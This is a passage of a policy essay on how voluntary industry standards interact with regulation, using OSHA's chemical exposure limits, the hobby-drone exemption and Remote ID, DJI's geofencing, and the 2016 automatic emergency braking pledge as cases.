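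Alberta, Canada, also puts ACGIH's figures into law but has kept them more current. Its code mostly uses the 2006 list, and the Government of Alberta's *2026 OHS Code review survey* (2026) proposes adopting the 2024 list, with some exceptions. That is still a long gap, so procedure isn't the only cause of delay. NIOSH, the US federal institute that researches workplace hazards, can change its advice without making a rule, but it didn't propose replacing its 1972 carbon monoxide recommendations until November 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Proposed Federal Update Would Shift Carbon Monoxide Guidance* (2026).

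Tying the law automatically to ACGIH's latest list would have avoided most of the lag, but it would also have let a private committee control the law. Castleman and Ziem point out that automatic updates would have weakened some limits. ACGIH raised its limits for two lead compounds used in gasoline after a DuPont employee reported encouraging results, apparently by telephone, a day or two before the committee decided.

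OSHA now calls many of its limits "outdated and inadequate" and says it has issued new ones for only 16 agents since 1970. In 2026 it reopened 14 proposals on its chemical standards for comment, but these concern respirators (AIHA, 2026). States can set stricter limits. In November 2026 California proposed a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, another solvent. Its standards board estimates that the change would cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 (Occupational Health & Safety, *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE*, 2026).

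### What workers gained from early limits

Before 1971, state and local agencies had few staff and little power over the air in factories. The new limits gave federal inspectors something to enforce almost immediately. Through full rulemaking, OSHA covered 24 substances in about 17 years, and at that pace it would have needed about 300 years to cover 425. Had OSHA relied on rulemaking alone, most of these chemicals would realistically have had no federal limit in the 1970s.

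It is harder to say how much illness the limits prevented. If they mostly reflected what companies could already achieve, they would have changed little at a typical plant and had the most effect at the worst ones. Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011) hold in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* that experience has repeatedly shown exposure limits to be useful. That supports having limits, but it is little evidence that the 1968 limits were strict enough.

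The old figures also still shape practice. In a survey of safety staff described in ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*, 85% used OSHA's limits, 35% used ACGIH's and 24% used their company's own, which were almost always stricter than OSHA's. In 2013 OSHA published stricter recommendations next to its legal limits, but its head said inspectors would not cite companies for exceeding the recommendations, according to ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills*. Manufacturers have used ACGIH's limits as a defense in court, arguing that they could not have foreseen harm at exposures below those limits.

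If OSHA's estimate of 683 deaths a year had held from 1993 to 2026, the return to the old limits would have caused more than 22,000 deaths. The true number is probably lower, since some exposures fell anyway and the court found much of OSHA's analysis inadequate. But even a small fraction of that number would be a lot of deaths from a procedural problem. Section 6(a) let OSHA adopt limits quickly, but a different section governed their revision. Congress could have set a deadline for reviewing each limit, or created a simpler procedure for replacing it, and workers would still have had the first limits in 1971.

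## Hobby drones: a club safety code that barred the regulator from acting

Congress can also stop a regulator from writing rules at all. In 2012 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making new rules for hobbyists who flew model aircraft under a club's safety guidelines. Over the next six years, cheap camera drones turned the hobby into a mass market, and many of the new fliers had no connection to any club.

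### The club code before 2012

For decades the FAA relied on voluntary rules for model aircraft. Its one-page *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981) asked fliers to choose sites away from populated areas, stay below 400 feet, give way to full-size aircraft and notify any airport within three miles. In 2007 the agency applied mandatory rules to commercial drones but kept this advice for hobbyists.

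The main hobby association, the Academy of Model Aeronautics, had its own code. The version in force from January 2011, printed in the magazine *Model Aviation* as the *AMA National Safety Code* (2013), required fliers to yield to aircraft carrying people, avoid careless flying, and follow any extra rules at their flying site. Very large models and those with turbine engines came under separate Academy programs. On altitude, the code was looser than the FAA's advice because it applied the 400-foot limit only near airports.

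The Academy wrote the code for its members. It had 140,000 members and 2,400 clubs, according to its *AMA Works to Amend Reauthorization Bill Providing Relief for Model Aviation* (2011). Members had to sign the code and received insurance, and other fliers at a club field could see who was breaking the rules.

### How the Academy won section 336

While the FAA was preparing a rule for small drones, it asked a committee of officials, manufacturers, pilots and hobbyists for advice. The Small Unmanned Aircraft System Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Comprehensive Set of Recommendations for sUAS Regulatory Development* (2009) proposed two ways to regulate model aircraft. Hobbyists who followed club standards that the FAA had accepted would be exempt from the rest of the rule. Everyone else would have to stay below 400 feet, keep three nautical miles from airports unless they had permission, and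 not use turbine engines. Club standards would have become a means of compliance, and the FAA could have rejected any that were too weak.

The Academy had a seat on the committee and dissented. It considered the limits on fliers outside the clubs unrealistic and unenforceable, and wanted to delete them all. It also thought a 400-foot limit everywhere was needlessly strict, since in its experience the main danger to other aircraft was within three miles of an airport. By December 2011, a draft rule with both routes had reached the Secretary of Transportation. Rich Hanson, the Academy's head of government affairs, called the expected restrictions "alarming" in Model Aviation's *AMA in Action* (2012).

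By then the Academy had gone to Congress. In February 2011 Senator James Inhofe added an exemption for model aircraft to the Senate's FAA bill, and tens of thousands of Academy members wrote, phoned or donated in support. The Academy later called the provision "the AMA amendment". House and Senate negotiators narrowed it to hobby flying and added two safety conditions. It became section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which President Obama signed in February 2012.

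The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 658, FAA Reauthorization and Reform Act of 2012* (2012) contains the final text. The FAA could not make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met five conditions:

1. The owner flew it strictly as a hobby or for recreation.
2. The flier followed a "community-based set of safety guidelines" and flew within the programming of a nationwide community-based organization.
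3. It weighed no more than 55 pounds, unless such an organization had certified it through a safety program.
4. It gave way to aircraft with people on board and didn't interfere with them.
5. The flier told the airport and its control tower before flying within five miles.

A model aircraft also had to stay within its operator's sight. The FAA could still take action against anyone who endangered other aircraft, but only after they had done so.

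The second condition made the Academy's code central to the law. The negotiators had in mind a membership association that gives its members safety guidelines and lobbies the government on their behalf. This closely describes the Academy, which the FAA named as an example in its *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014). But section 336 set no minimum content for the guidelines and gave the FAA no power to approve them. It also did not tie the law to one edition of the code, as incorporation by reference would have done. The Academy could therefore make the code stricter or weaker at any time, and the FAA could not intervene.

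### Drones outside the clubs

Congress had designed the exemption for a fairly small group of enthusiasts. General Aviation News' *As drone sales soar, majority of reports remain simple sightings* (2017) cites Consumer Technology Association figures of 700,000 drones sold in 2015 and 2.4 million in 2016. It also reports growth of 112%, which would put 2015 sales at about 1.1 million, so the 700,000 figure may be too low, but sales at least doubled. By March 2017, more than 770,000 drone operators had registered with the FAA. The Academy said it had 200,000 members in 2018, so even if every member had registered, they would have made up only about a quarter of registered operators.

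Many new fliers assumed that section 336 covered them and ignored the Academy's procedures, according to the law firm Wiley's *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*. The Academy did little to clarify this. In replies to readers of its 2016 post *Special Rule for Model Aircraft Remains Intact*, an official wrote that only members could operate within its safety program. One reader then quoted an earlier message from the same official saying that people could follow most of the code without joining, and that the Academy would not use section 336 to recruit.

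The answer mattered because a hobbyist who failed any of the five conditions lost the exemption. From 2016, that hobbyist came under Part 107, the FAA's new rule for small drones, which was designed mainly for commercial operators and requires a pilot certificate. In principle, someone who bought a drone to film a beach holiday had to join the hobby's safety program or get the same certificate as a commercial drone pilot. But people on the ground couldn't tell which rules applied to a drone by watching it fly.

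Reports of drones near airports and other aircraft rose at the same time. Drone U, a training company, counted 1,210 sightings in the FAA's data for 2015, 1,762 for 2016 and 2,121 for 2017 (*UAS Sightings Reported to the FAA*, 2019). These figures are weak evidence of danger. The FAA could not verify that small drones were involved in most of the sightings, according to *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Academy argued that most reports described someone simply seeing a drone, with no apparent safety risk.

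### Registration, struck down and restored

The FAA responded in December 2015 by requiring owners of drones weighing 0.55 to 55 pounds, including hobbyists, to register. They had to give their name and addresses, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with a number so that the authorities could trace it. Those who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison (Tidgren, 2017, *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*).

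John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the registration rule without a lawyer and won. The FAA argued that federal law had always required owners to register aircraft, and that it had merely stopped making an exception for models. Kavanaugh (2017), writing for the appeals court in *Taylor v. Huerta*, rejected this because the rule placed new duties and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the FAA. He held that it clearly violated Section 336, which prohibited rules about model aircraft. He accepted that registration might improve safety to some degree but left it to Congress to decide whether to lift the ban.

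The ruling exempted fewer people than it first appeared to. Taylor brought a second case, *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, and lost. In that decision, Garland (2018) explained that section 336 protected only hobbyists who met all five conditions. The registration rule had been unlawful because it made no exception for those hobbyists. The FAA could regulate everyone else, and had continued to require them to register.

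Congress restored the whole registration rule in December 2017, in the annual defense authorization act, about seven months after the court struck it down for hobbyists. The act gave the FAA no other new power over hobbyists.

### What replaced section 336

Pressure for a full repeal came largely from companies that wanted to fly drones commercially. The FAA would not expand routine flights over people or beyond the operator's sight until it could identify drones in the air, and Wiley's lawyers thought an identification system would not work if hobbyists were exempt. The companies therefore had a reason to campaign for stricter rules on hobbyists. In April 2018 the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, called for Congress to replace section 336. The Academy replied that for-profit companies should not "dictate legislation abolishing a segment of the hobby", as McNabb (2018) reports in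 *The Argument Over Section 336*. It accepted, however, that remote identification made sense for more sophisticated drones.

That month the House passed a bill containing two contradictory amendments. One, from Representative Mark Sanford, kept the ban on most rules for simpler model aircraft. The other, from Representative Peter DeFazio, let the FAA apply general drone rules to everyone. The final law followed DeFazio's approach. In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336 and replaced it with what the FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft; Withdrawal* (2019) describes as an exception for limited recreational flying.

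| | FAA advice, 1981 | Section 336, 2012 | Replacement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 400 feet, voluntary | Left to club guidelines | 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace |
| Near airports | Notice within 3 miles, voluntary | Notice within 5 miles | FAA permission in controlled airspace |
| Registration | No | Not a condition | Yes, above 0.55 pounds |
| Safety test | No | No | Yes |
| Club guidelines | No role | Required, without FAA approval | Required, developed in coordination with the FAA |

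Hobbyists must also give way to aircraft with people on board and keep the drone in sight, or have an observer beside them who can see it. Anyone who doesn't meet the conditions must follow Part 107. The FAA can make further rules for hobbyists, and it has since used this power to require remote identification.

Club guidelines thus remained part of the law but could no longer stop the FAA from regulating. The FAA decides which organizations it recognizes. Section 336 required hobbyists both to follow the guidelines and to fly within an organization's programming, whereas the 2018 law requires only one of these, so people can comply without joining an organization. The arrangement resembles the one the committee had proposed in 2009, except that the 400-foot limit now also applies to club members unless the FAA allows them to fly higher.

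### The hobbyists' safety record

The Academy argued mainly that its members had earned the exemption. In 2012 it described model aviation's record over 75 years as "impeccable" and better than that of any other kind of flying. It also argued that self-policing spared the FAA work that it had too few staff to do. Both points had some merit. By Hanson's account, the FAA believed that flying under an organized safety program carried much less risk. The agency was also poorly prepared to supervise drones. In April 2016 its inspectors had no formal classroom training on them and only two outdated online courses, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016).

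But the Academy did not support its claim with a count of flights or accidents. Even if its members' record was as good as it said, they had chosen to join an association and could learn from each other at club fields, so they might have flown carefully under any code. Their record is a fair argument against imposing burdensome rules on club members, but it is little evidence of how safely a first-time buyer who has never read the code would fly. The rule that the Academy opposed in 2011 would have treated the two groups differently.

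### Why Congress could reverse the exemption

Section 336 lasted less than seven years despite having an organized and energetic defender, while OSHA's old chemical limits survived although few groups openly defended them. Much of the difference comes from how often Congress returned to each subject. The FAA's legal authority and funding expire unless Congress renews them, so opponents of section 336 had regular chances to attach a repeal to a bill that had to pass. The Academy had to defend its exemption each time, and it succeeded in July 2016, when a short-term extension preserved section 336, but failed in 2018. Congress has no similar deadline for reconsidering the chemical limits.

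Drone companies also backed repeal of section 336, since they stood to gain new markets and already had lobbyists in Washington. Scattered airline passengers would probably have found such a campaign too costly, as the forestalling model predicts. The court's decision helped by making clear that only Congress could solve the problem. If the judges had accepted the FAA's strained reading of the statute, the pressure for repeal might have been weaker.

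The six-year ban probably delayed limits on hobbyists by only about two years. Hanson expected the FAA to propose its small-drone rule around the start of 2012, but the agency did not do so until February 2015 and finished it in June 2016. If limits on hobbyists had stayed in that rule and moved at the same pace, they would have taken effect in 2016, about two years before Congress repealed section 336. The FAA's data on unsafe flying were too poor to show how many accidents, if any, the delay caused. Registration might have improved the data by letting investigators trace more of the drones they recovered.

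## Drone technical standards: geofencing, remote identification and flights beyond sight

While section 336 stopped the FAA from making rules for hobbyists, the Chinese company DJI, the largest drone maker, was restricting them through its software. In 2013 it began programming its drones to stay away from airports. No American law required this, so DJI was able to stop doing it in January 2025.

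### DJI's geofence

A geofence is a virtual boundary on a map. DJI's software compared a drone's satellite position with a stored map of restricted zones and prevented the drone from entering them. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in* (2025), DJI began with airports and added more zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. Operators with permission to fly in a blocked zone had to apply to DJI for an unlocking license, and DJI staff reviewed each application by hand.

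US law puts the duty to avoid restricted airspace on the operator, so a company could legally sell a drone capable of flying over a runway. An FAA spokesman told The Verge that the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers" (*DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*). DJI's block on flights over airports therefore went well beyond what the law required, and it worked even on people who had never read the rules. The block was one company's product feature rather than a voluntary standard, because other makers had not agreed to a common specification, but DJI sold so many drones that it affected much of the market.

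On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced its own maps with the FAA's and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). The app now shows an alert that the operator can dismiss before flying on.

DJI explained that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that in more than a decade none had made geofencing compulsory. They had preferred other tools, including Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast their identity. Geofencing also annoyed customers, who could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport through an automated system but might then have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI considered these delays unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.

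### Whether the low legal floor caused the change

US law had never required geofencing, yet DJI kept its block for more than eleven years, so the lack of a legal requirement can't fully explain why DJI removed it. DJI introduced the block when there were few formal drone rules, but by 2025 it could point to official maps, automated approvals and Remote ID as substitutes.

DJI had previously loosened its geofencing after a change in the law. Bloomberg Government's *Gatwick-Style Drone Chaos Could Happen Here, Absent FAA Clarity* reports that the company abandoned its five-mile circles around airports weeks after a new aviation law passed. At low-risk airports, the new maps let drones fly up to the edge of a rectangle three-quarters of a mile wide around the runway. DJI's spokesman said the five-mile limit had been "just sort of slapped in there" when the FAA was being very cautious.

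Some people suspected a political motive in 2025. Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that DJI made its announcement ten days after the Commerce Department took a step toward banning its drones. DJI denied any connection, and the dates mostly support its denial. The company had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, and in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. It said it had planned to update its American drones months earlier. Later in 2025, DJI (2025) extended the change to every remaining market and announced that it would close its unlocking service. The dispute with the US government may have affected when DJI made the change in the United States, but it can't explain a worldwide policy that started in Europe.

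DJI probably made the change for commercial reasons. The block delayed its customers, and once regulators had their own tools, DJI saw less reason to keep it. A legal duty to geofence would have prevented the change, so the weak minimum standard allowed it but was not the main reason for it.

Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, criticized the decision. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Remote ID can help the police find such a pilot, but only once the drone is in the air. Hobby drones weighing less than 250 grams don't need it, and their owners can turn it off. On January 9, 2025, a DJI drone of that size hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and temporarily grounded it. The collision happened before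 DJI removed the block, and Moore notes that geofencing may have been irrelevant, since the aircraft appears to have been outside the restricted zones.

There is little evidence about how the change affected safety. DJI said its European update had produced no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by university researchers for the FAA, predicted more flights into protected airspace, but the researchers had finished collecting data before DJI acted.

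DJI's software block had not prevented all illegal flying. General Aviation News (2020) describes an earlier study that detected 271 drone flights, only 19 of which had FAA approval for that place and time. DJI had already shrunk its zones by then, so many of these flights may have been in airspace where the law required permission but the software didn't block them.

### From an industry standard to the Remote ID rule

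The FAA's final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), describes Remote ID as a "digital license plate". From takeoff to shutdown, the drone broadcasts an identifying number, its position, height and speed, the control station's position, the time and whether there is an emergency. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, which usually travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. But only the FAA can match the number to a registered owner, and it shares the owner's name with authorized police and security staff.

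In 2016, Congress told the FAA to bring companies together to develop consensus standards for identifying drones remotely, and then to issue rules or guidance based on them. ASTM's standard, F3411, specifies how a drone can identify itself by local broadcast and over the internet, but leaves regulators to decide what to require.

The FAA's December 2019 proposal on remote identification would have required nearly all drones to send their data over the internet to a private service supplier, and most to broadcast it as well. After receiving about 53,000 comments, many of them from hobbyists, the FAA dropped the internet requirement.

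| | ASTM F3411 | FAA proposal, 2019 | FAA rule, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local broadcast | Method provided | Required for most drones | Required |
| Internet reporting | Method provided | Required | Not required |
| Drones built without Remote ID | Left to regulators | Approved sites only | Approved sites, or add a broadcast module |

A module broadcasts the takeoff point instead of the operator's current position, so it is less useful for finding an operator who has moved. But it let people keep using drones they already owned. Allowing modules and dropping internet reporting cut the FAA's estimate of the rule's ten-year net cost from $582 million to $227 million.

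The FAA said it dropped internet reporting because of security, privacy, poor connectivity and regulatory difficulties (Reichmann, 2021, *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules*). It also admitted that it had not foreseen many of the problems. Companies helping it plan the system had said it was hard to write common technical specifications for drones not yet designed (DroneXL, 2020, *FAA Remote ID for drones final rule*). Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, opposed the decision. Supporters of internet reporting argued that relying on broadcasts alone created its own privacy problems and held back innovation.

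The final rule was stricter than the 2019 proposal in one respect. The proposal would have let some drones report only over the internet. EPIC, a privacy group that wanted the public to have real-time access to the data, noted in *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021) that the FAA removed this option.

The ASTM standard already provided for internet reporting, and some of the industry wanted it, so the standard didn't cause the FAA to require less. The FAA then expected companies to add internet reporting voluntarily. Representatives of a commercial drone group told GAO that companies generally had little interest in doing so, citing practical problems such as signal interference (*Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace*, 2024). Including internet reporting in the standard as an optional method evidently wasn't enough to get companies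 to build the system.

Authentication, another optional feature of F3411, lets a receiver check that a message came from the drone it names. *TBRD* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate the broadcasts, points out that the FAA does not require this check. Without it, someone with a transmitter could broadcast signals for a drone that doesn't exist or make a real one appear to be somewhere else.

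### What the FAA added to ASTM's method

The FAA's 2021 rule sets the results a drone must achieve and lets anyone propose a means of compliance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Remote ID Means of Compliance* (2022), known as F3586, is one such means, written as an "overlay" on an older standard, F3411. It makes some optional parts of F3411 mandatory and changes some values to fit the rule.

ASTM submitted F3586 in May 2022, and the FAA accepted it with changes about three months later. The FAA's rule requires Remote ID equipment to resist tampering, and ASTM's main safeguard was to hide certain settings from the user. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), the FAA found this inadequate and added three requirements. The system must protect the broadcast from attempts to alter or disable it. It must also make its parts harder to modify or disable.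 Finally, each manufacturer must judge whether hiding the settings is enough protection and add more if it isn't.

These additions are broad and set no measurable level of resistance, so manufacturers still have a lot of room to interpret them. But they show how a regulator can use an industry standard without accepting its weakest part. The FAA could compare the standard with the result it had already written into law. OSHA had no such benchmark when it adopted its chemical limits in 1971, and correcting them later required a full rulemaking.

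The FAA had less control over the timetable. It published its rule in January 2021, but ASTM didn't submit its method, F3586, for another 16 months. The FAA accepted the method only five weeks before manufacturers' deadline of September 16, 2022, and delayed enforcement by three months. FAA (2022) said it expected companies that had helped to develop F3586 to need less time than if the whole method were new to them. Serving on the committee therefore gave a company a head start over competitors who first saw the standard when it came out. Operators were due to comply in September 2023, but the FAA gave them until March 2024.

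### How well Remote ID works

Early compliance among manufacturers was poor. SkySafe, a drone-tracking company, tested products from seven brands in early 2024, more than a year after the FAA's extended deadline for manufacturers. In the grades published by ASDNews (2024), only Skydio was "Fully Ready". DJI had minor issues, Parrot needed improvement, Autel had major flaws, and SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec were not compliant. SkySafe has a commercial interest in the subject, and the test is now old.

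In April 2025, owners had listed Remote ID equipment on 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones, according to FAA figures reported by ASSURE. These figures show only what owners had told the FAA, although *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) describes them as the shares of drones actually broadcasting. Some owners who had not listed the equipment may no longer fly, or may fly only at approved sites where Remote ID isn't required. Even so, the figures suggest that a large part of the fleet still lacked the equipment needed to fly legally elsewhere.

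The signal also has a short range. Sensors in the ASSURE study picked up drones reliably within one mile and almost never beyond ten. A sensor with a radius of one mile covers about three square miles, so a city of 300 square miles would need at least 100 of them for reliable coverage.

Remote ID has at least given researchers better data on rule-breaking. In the ASSURE study, about 22% of drone activity was above the usual 400-foot limit. The follow-up, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, has also found many flights above the limits for particular areas near airports, although its preliminary results show that most activity is low, slow and close to the operator.

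Police have found Remote ID harder to use. GAO reported in June 2024 that the tribal, state and local forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received nothing from the FAA on how to use it. To learn who owned a drone, an officer had to ask one of 25 federal agents, who had other duties and typically replied within 48 hours. Most of the flights ASSURE recorded lasted less than 35 minutes, so a drone could land before the officer got an answer. An officer with a receiver could still see where the operator was if the drone had built-in Remote ID and was close enough.

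The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were working on direct access for police, but GAO found that neither had a plan or timeline for finishing. Later that year, during a wave of drone sightings in the Northeast, the FAA told Fox News that it was still developing the system. A compulsory broadcast makes it possible to find a careless operator, but only with equipment and staff that the rule didn't provide.

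### Part 108 and manufacturers' declarations

Under Remote ID, a manufacturer declares to the FAA that its product follows a method the agency has accepted. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would extend this approach to whole aircraft and allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, for work such as package delivery and pipeline inspection. Such flights now need individual permission. Some delivery companies have also obtained type certificates, which require the FAA to approve the design of the aircraft and all its parts.

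Part 108 would replace type certification with a declaration by the manufacturer. The FAA would state in general terms what a drone must be able to do, and standards bodies such as ASTM would write detailed requirements and tests. Once the FAA accepted those standards, a manufacturer would test its own drone and declare that it complied. The FAA could reject the declaration, but it would not approve the design part by part. The proposal covers drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, so a false declaration could do far more harm than a faulty Remote ID signal.

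The case for declarations is that certification is slow and expensive for products that companies redesign often. The FAA has also accepted declarations for light-sport airplanes since 2004. The main objection is that manufacturers would help write the standards and then judge their own compliance. Experience with Remote ID partly supports both sides. The FAA noticed the weak tampering provision before it accepted ASTM's method, which suggests its review of standards can work. SkySafe's results suggest that drones on sale need checking too, though some of the worst performers may never have filed a declaration. If the FAA relies on declarations, it will need to buy drones and test them, or have someone independent do it.

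It would also depend on the standards bodies finishing on time. If they took as long as ASTM did with Remote ID, companies could wait more than a year after the final rule for a standard to follow, and might press the FAA to accept an incomplete one.

Another dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that airplanes and helicopters that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. This would not apply to aircraft using an airport or heliport, in the airspace around busy airports, or over the most densely populated areas. Pilots can hardly avoid a small drone they can't see. On the other hand, drones can more easily avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, and pilots could buy equipment to do so. A standards committee can specify how well a drone must detect other aircraft, but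 it shouldn't decide which pilots have to pay for new equipment or accept more risk.

The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026. GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and other aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions. The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10 and was still under review on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline.

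### The European drone classes

The European Union started with the law, a 2019 regulation that divided most small drones into numbered classes and set requirements for each, including limits on weight and speed. A C1 drone, for example, must weigh less than 900 grams and be able to identify itself remotely. European standards bodies then wrote the technical detail in the EN 4709 series. Companies therefore had influence over the test methods, but they couldn't use the standards to change the regulation's limits.

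This order didn't prevent delays or make every requirement strict. The standards took longer than planned, and the EU postponed the class-label requirement for new drones in the main low-risk category until January 2024. Many classes must have "geo-awareness", which warns the pilot about restricted airspace but doesn't have to stop the drone. DJI's block had been stricter than this for a decade. In January 2024, when the class labels became compulsory, the company began replacing the block with warnings, starting in countries whose official maps met the technical standards.

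## Automatic emergency braking: a 2016 pledge and the stricter rule that followed

In 2016, carmakers made a public promise about automatic emergency braking, whereas DJI had never promised to keep its geofence and so could drop it. American regulators wrote a binding rule for the braking technology in 2024. Both the promise and the rule set measurable requirements, so we can compare the voluntary minimum directly with the legal one.

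### How automatic braking works

The system scans the road ahead with radar, cameras or lasers, and uses software to detect when a crash is about to happen. Forward collision warning then alerts the driver with a light, sound or vibration. If the driver does nothing, crash imminent braking applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, dynamic brake support adds force.

Engineers first designed automatic emergency braking to prevent rear-end crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, counted nearly 2.2 million such crashes involving cars and light trucks in 2019, with 1,798 deaths. In the same year, 6,272 pedestrians died in crashes, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). A system that recognizes only other vehicles does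 not prevent these pedestrian deaths, which outnumber the deaths in rear-end crashes.

### The March 2016 pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. They had negotiated the terms with NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the technology standard three years sooner than a regulation could, because it thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a rule (IIHS, 2016). IIHS expected the earlier adoption to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

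Unlike most voluntary commitments, this one included a way to test compliance. The companies' letters, which Beuse (2016) filed in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*, describe two tests, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 12 mph and at 24 mph. A car could pass even if it hit the vehicle, as long as it slowed by an average of more than 10 mph in either test, or more than 5 mph in both, over five runs.

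Slowing from 24 to 14 mph removes about two-thirds of a crash's energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. But a company could instead pass on the 12 mph test alone, with a system that did nothing at 24 mph. The pledge did not require braking for pedestrians, tests in the dark or dynamic brake support. "Nearly all" meant 95% of a company's vehicles, and companies could exclude some models, such as police cars and those about to be redesigned.

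### The petition NHTSA refused

Two months before the pledge, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen had petitioned NHTSA to make all three braking functions compulsory on light vehicles. After the agency missed its 120-day deadline to reply, the groups criticized the pledge in a follow-up letter, the Center for Auto Safety's *January 12, 2016 Petition Requesting AEB Rulemaking* (2016). They objected that nobody could enforce the pledge and that a company whose brakes fell short would not have to recall anything. They also predicted that such low targets would "freeze" the technology for a decade, and pointed out that Honda was already selling cars that could stop from 40 mph without hitting a stationary vehicle. The groups later sued over the unanswered petition, and the founder of Consumer Watchdog complained that NHTSA had left a proven safety system to "the whims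 of the auto companies".

NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017. The agency expected the pledge, its own five-star ratings, and the ratings from IIHS and Consumer Reports to produce benefits "substantially similar" to those of the rule the groups wanted. It saw no evidence of a market failure, worried that a standard might hold back fast-changing software, and wanted to spend its staff time on other rules. It said it could start a rulemaking later if necessary.

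This is unusually direct evidence of forestalling, because the regulator gave the industry's pledge as a reason for not writing a rule. Unlike in the economic model, though, the pledge did not persuade campaigners to stop. The regulator had helped negotiate the pledge and preferred it to a rule.

### How quickly carmakers delivered

MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, tracks safety equipment using data from a group of large carmakers. Its *2021 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance (ADAS) Systems* (2022) reports that the share of studied vehicles with automatic braking rose from 5% in model year 2015 to 14% in 2016, about 36% in 2017 and 74% in 2020. The share reached 94% by model year 2023, according to National Collision Repairer's report on a later MITRE study.

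Not all of this growth was due to the pledge. The share nearly tripled between model years 2015 and 2016, too early for the pledge to have had much effect. Pedestrian braking, which the pledge didn't cover, rose from about 1% of vehicles in 2015 to 92% in 2023. Carmakers can often use the same cameras and radar for both kinds of braking, so the pledge may have made pedestrian braking cheaper to add. But these increases are also evidence that ratings and competition would have spread the technology widely without any pledge.

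The pledge probably mattered most to the slowest companies. By 2020, ten carmakers had met the target early, while five still had automatic braking on less than half of their vehicles (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*). Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram, then went from 43% to more than 95% in one year (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022). General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Kia reached 95% only in the pledge's final year (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

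We would expect this rush just before the deadline if the deadline influenced these companies. They faced no legal penalty, but each had to report its figures every year, and NHTSA and IIHS published the results by company name. Responsible Care had no comparable public reporting.

Gradual delivery disadvantaged people who bought cheaper cars. The Consumer Federation of America's *Automatic Emergency Braking, A Technological Vaccine Aimed at Reducing the Tragic Toll* (2017) called the early progress good news for luxury buyers and unfortunate for everyone else. Heavier vehicles also lagged. In late 2023 Stellantis had equipped only 47% of the heavier vehicles due to have automatic braking by 2025, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*.

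### Effects on crashes

IIHS research found that warning and automatic braking together cut rear-end crashes by about half. MITRE reached a similar figure with much more data. Its first study matched police crash reports from 13 states to equipment records for 47 million vehicles to compare rear-end crashes among vehicles with and without the system. The next round, which added three states and three model years, found a 46% reduction for vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. None of these studies was a randomized trial, and people who buy well-equipped cars may drive differently, but it is hard to doubt that the systems work when two research groups found an effect this large.

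The evidence for pedestrian braking is less consistent. MITRE found 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, whereas IIHS had estimated a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

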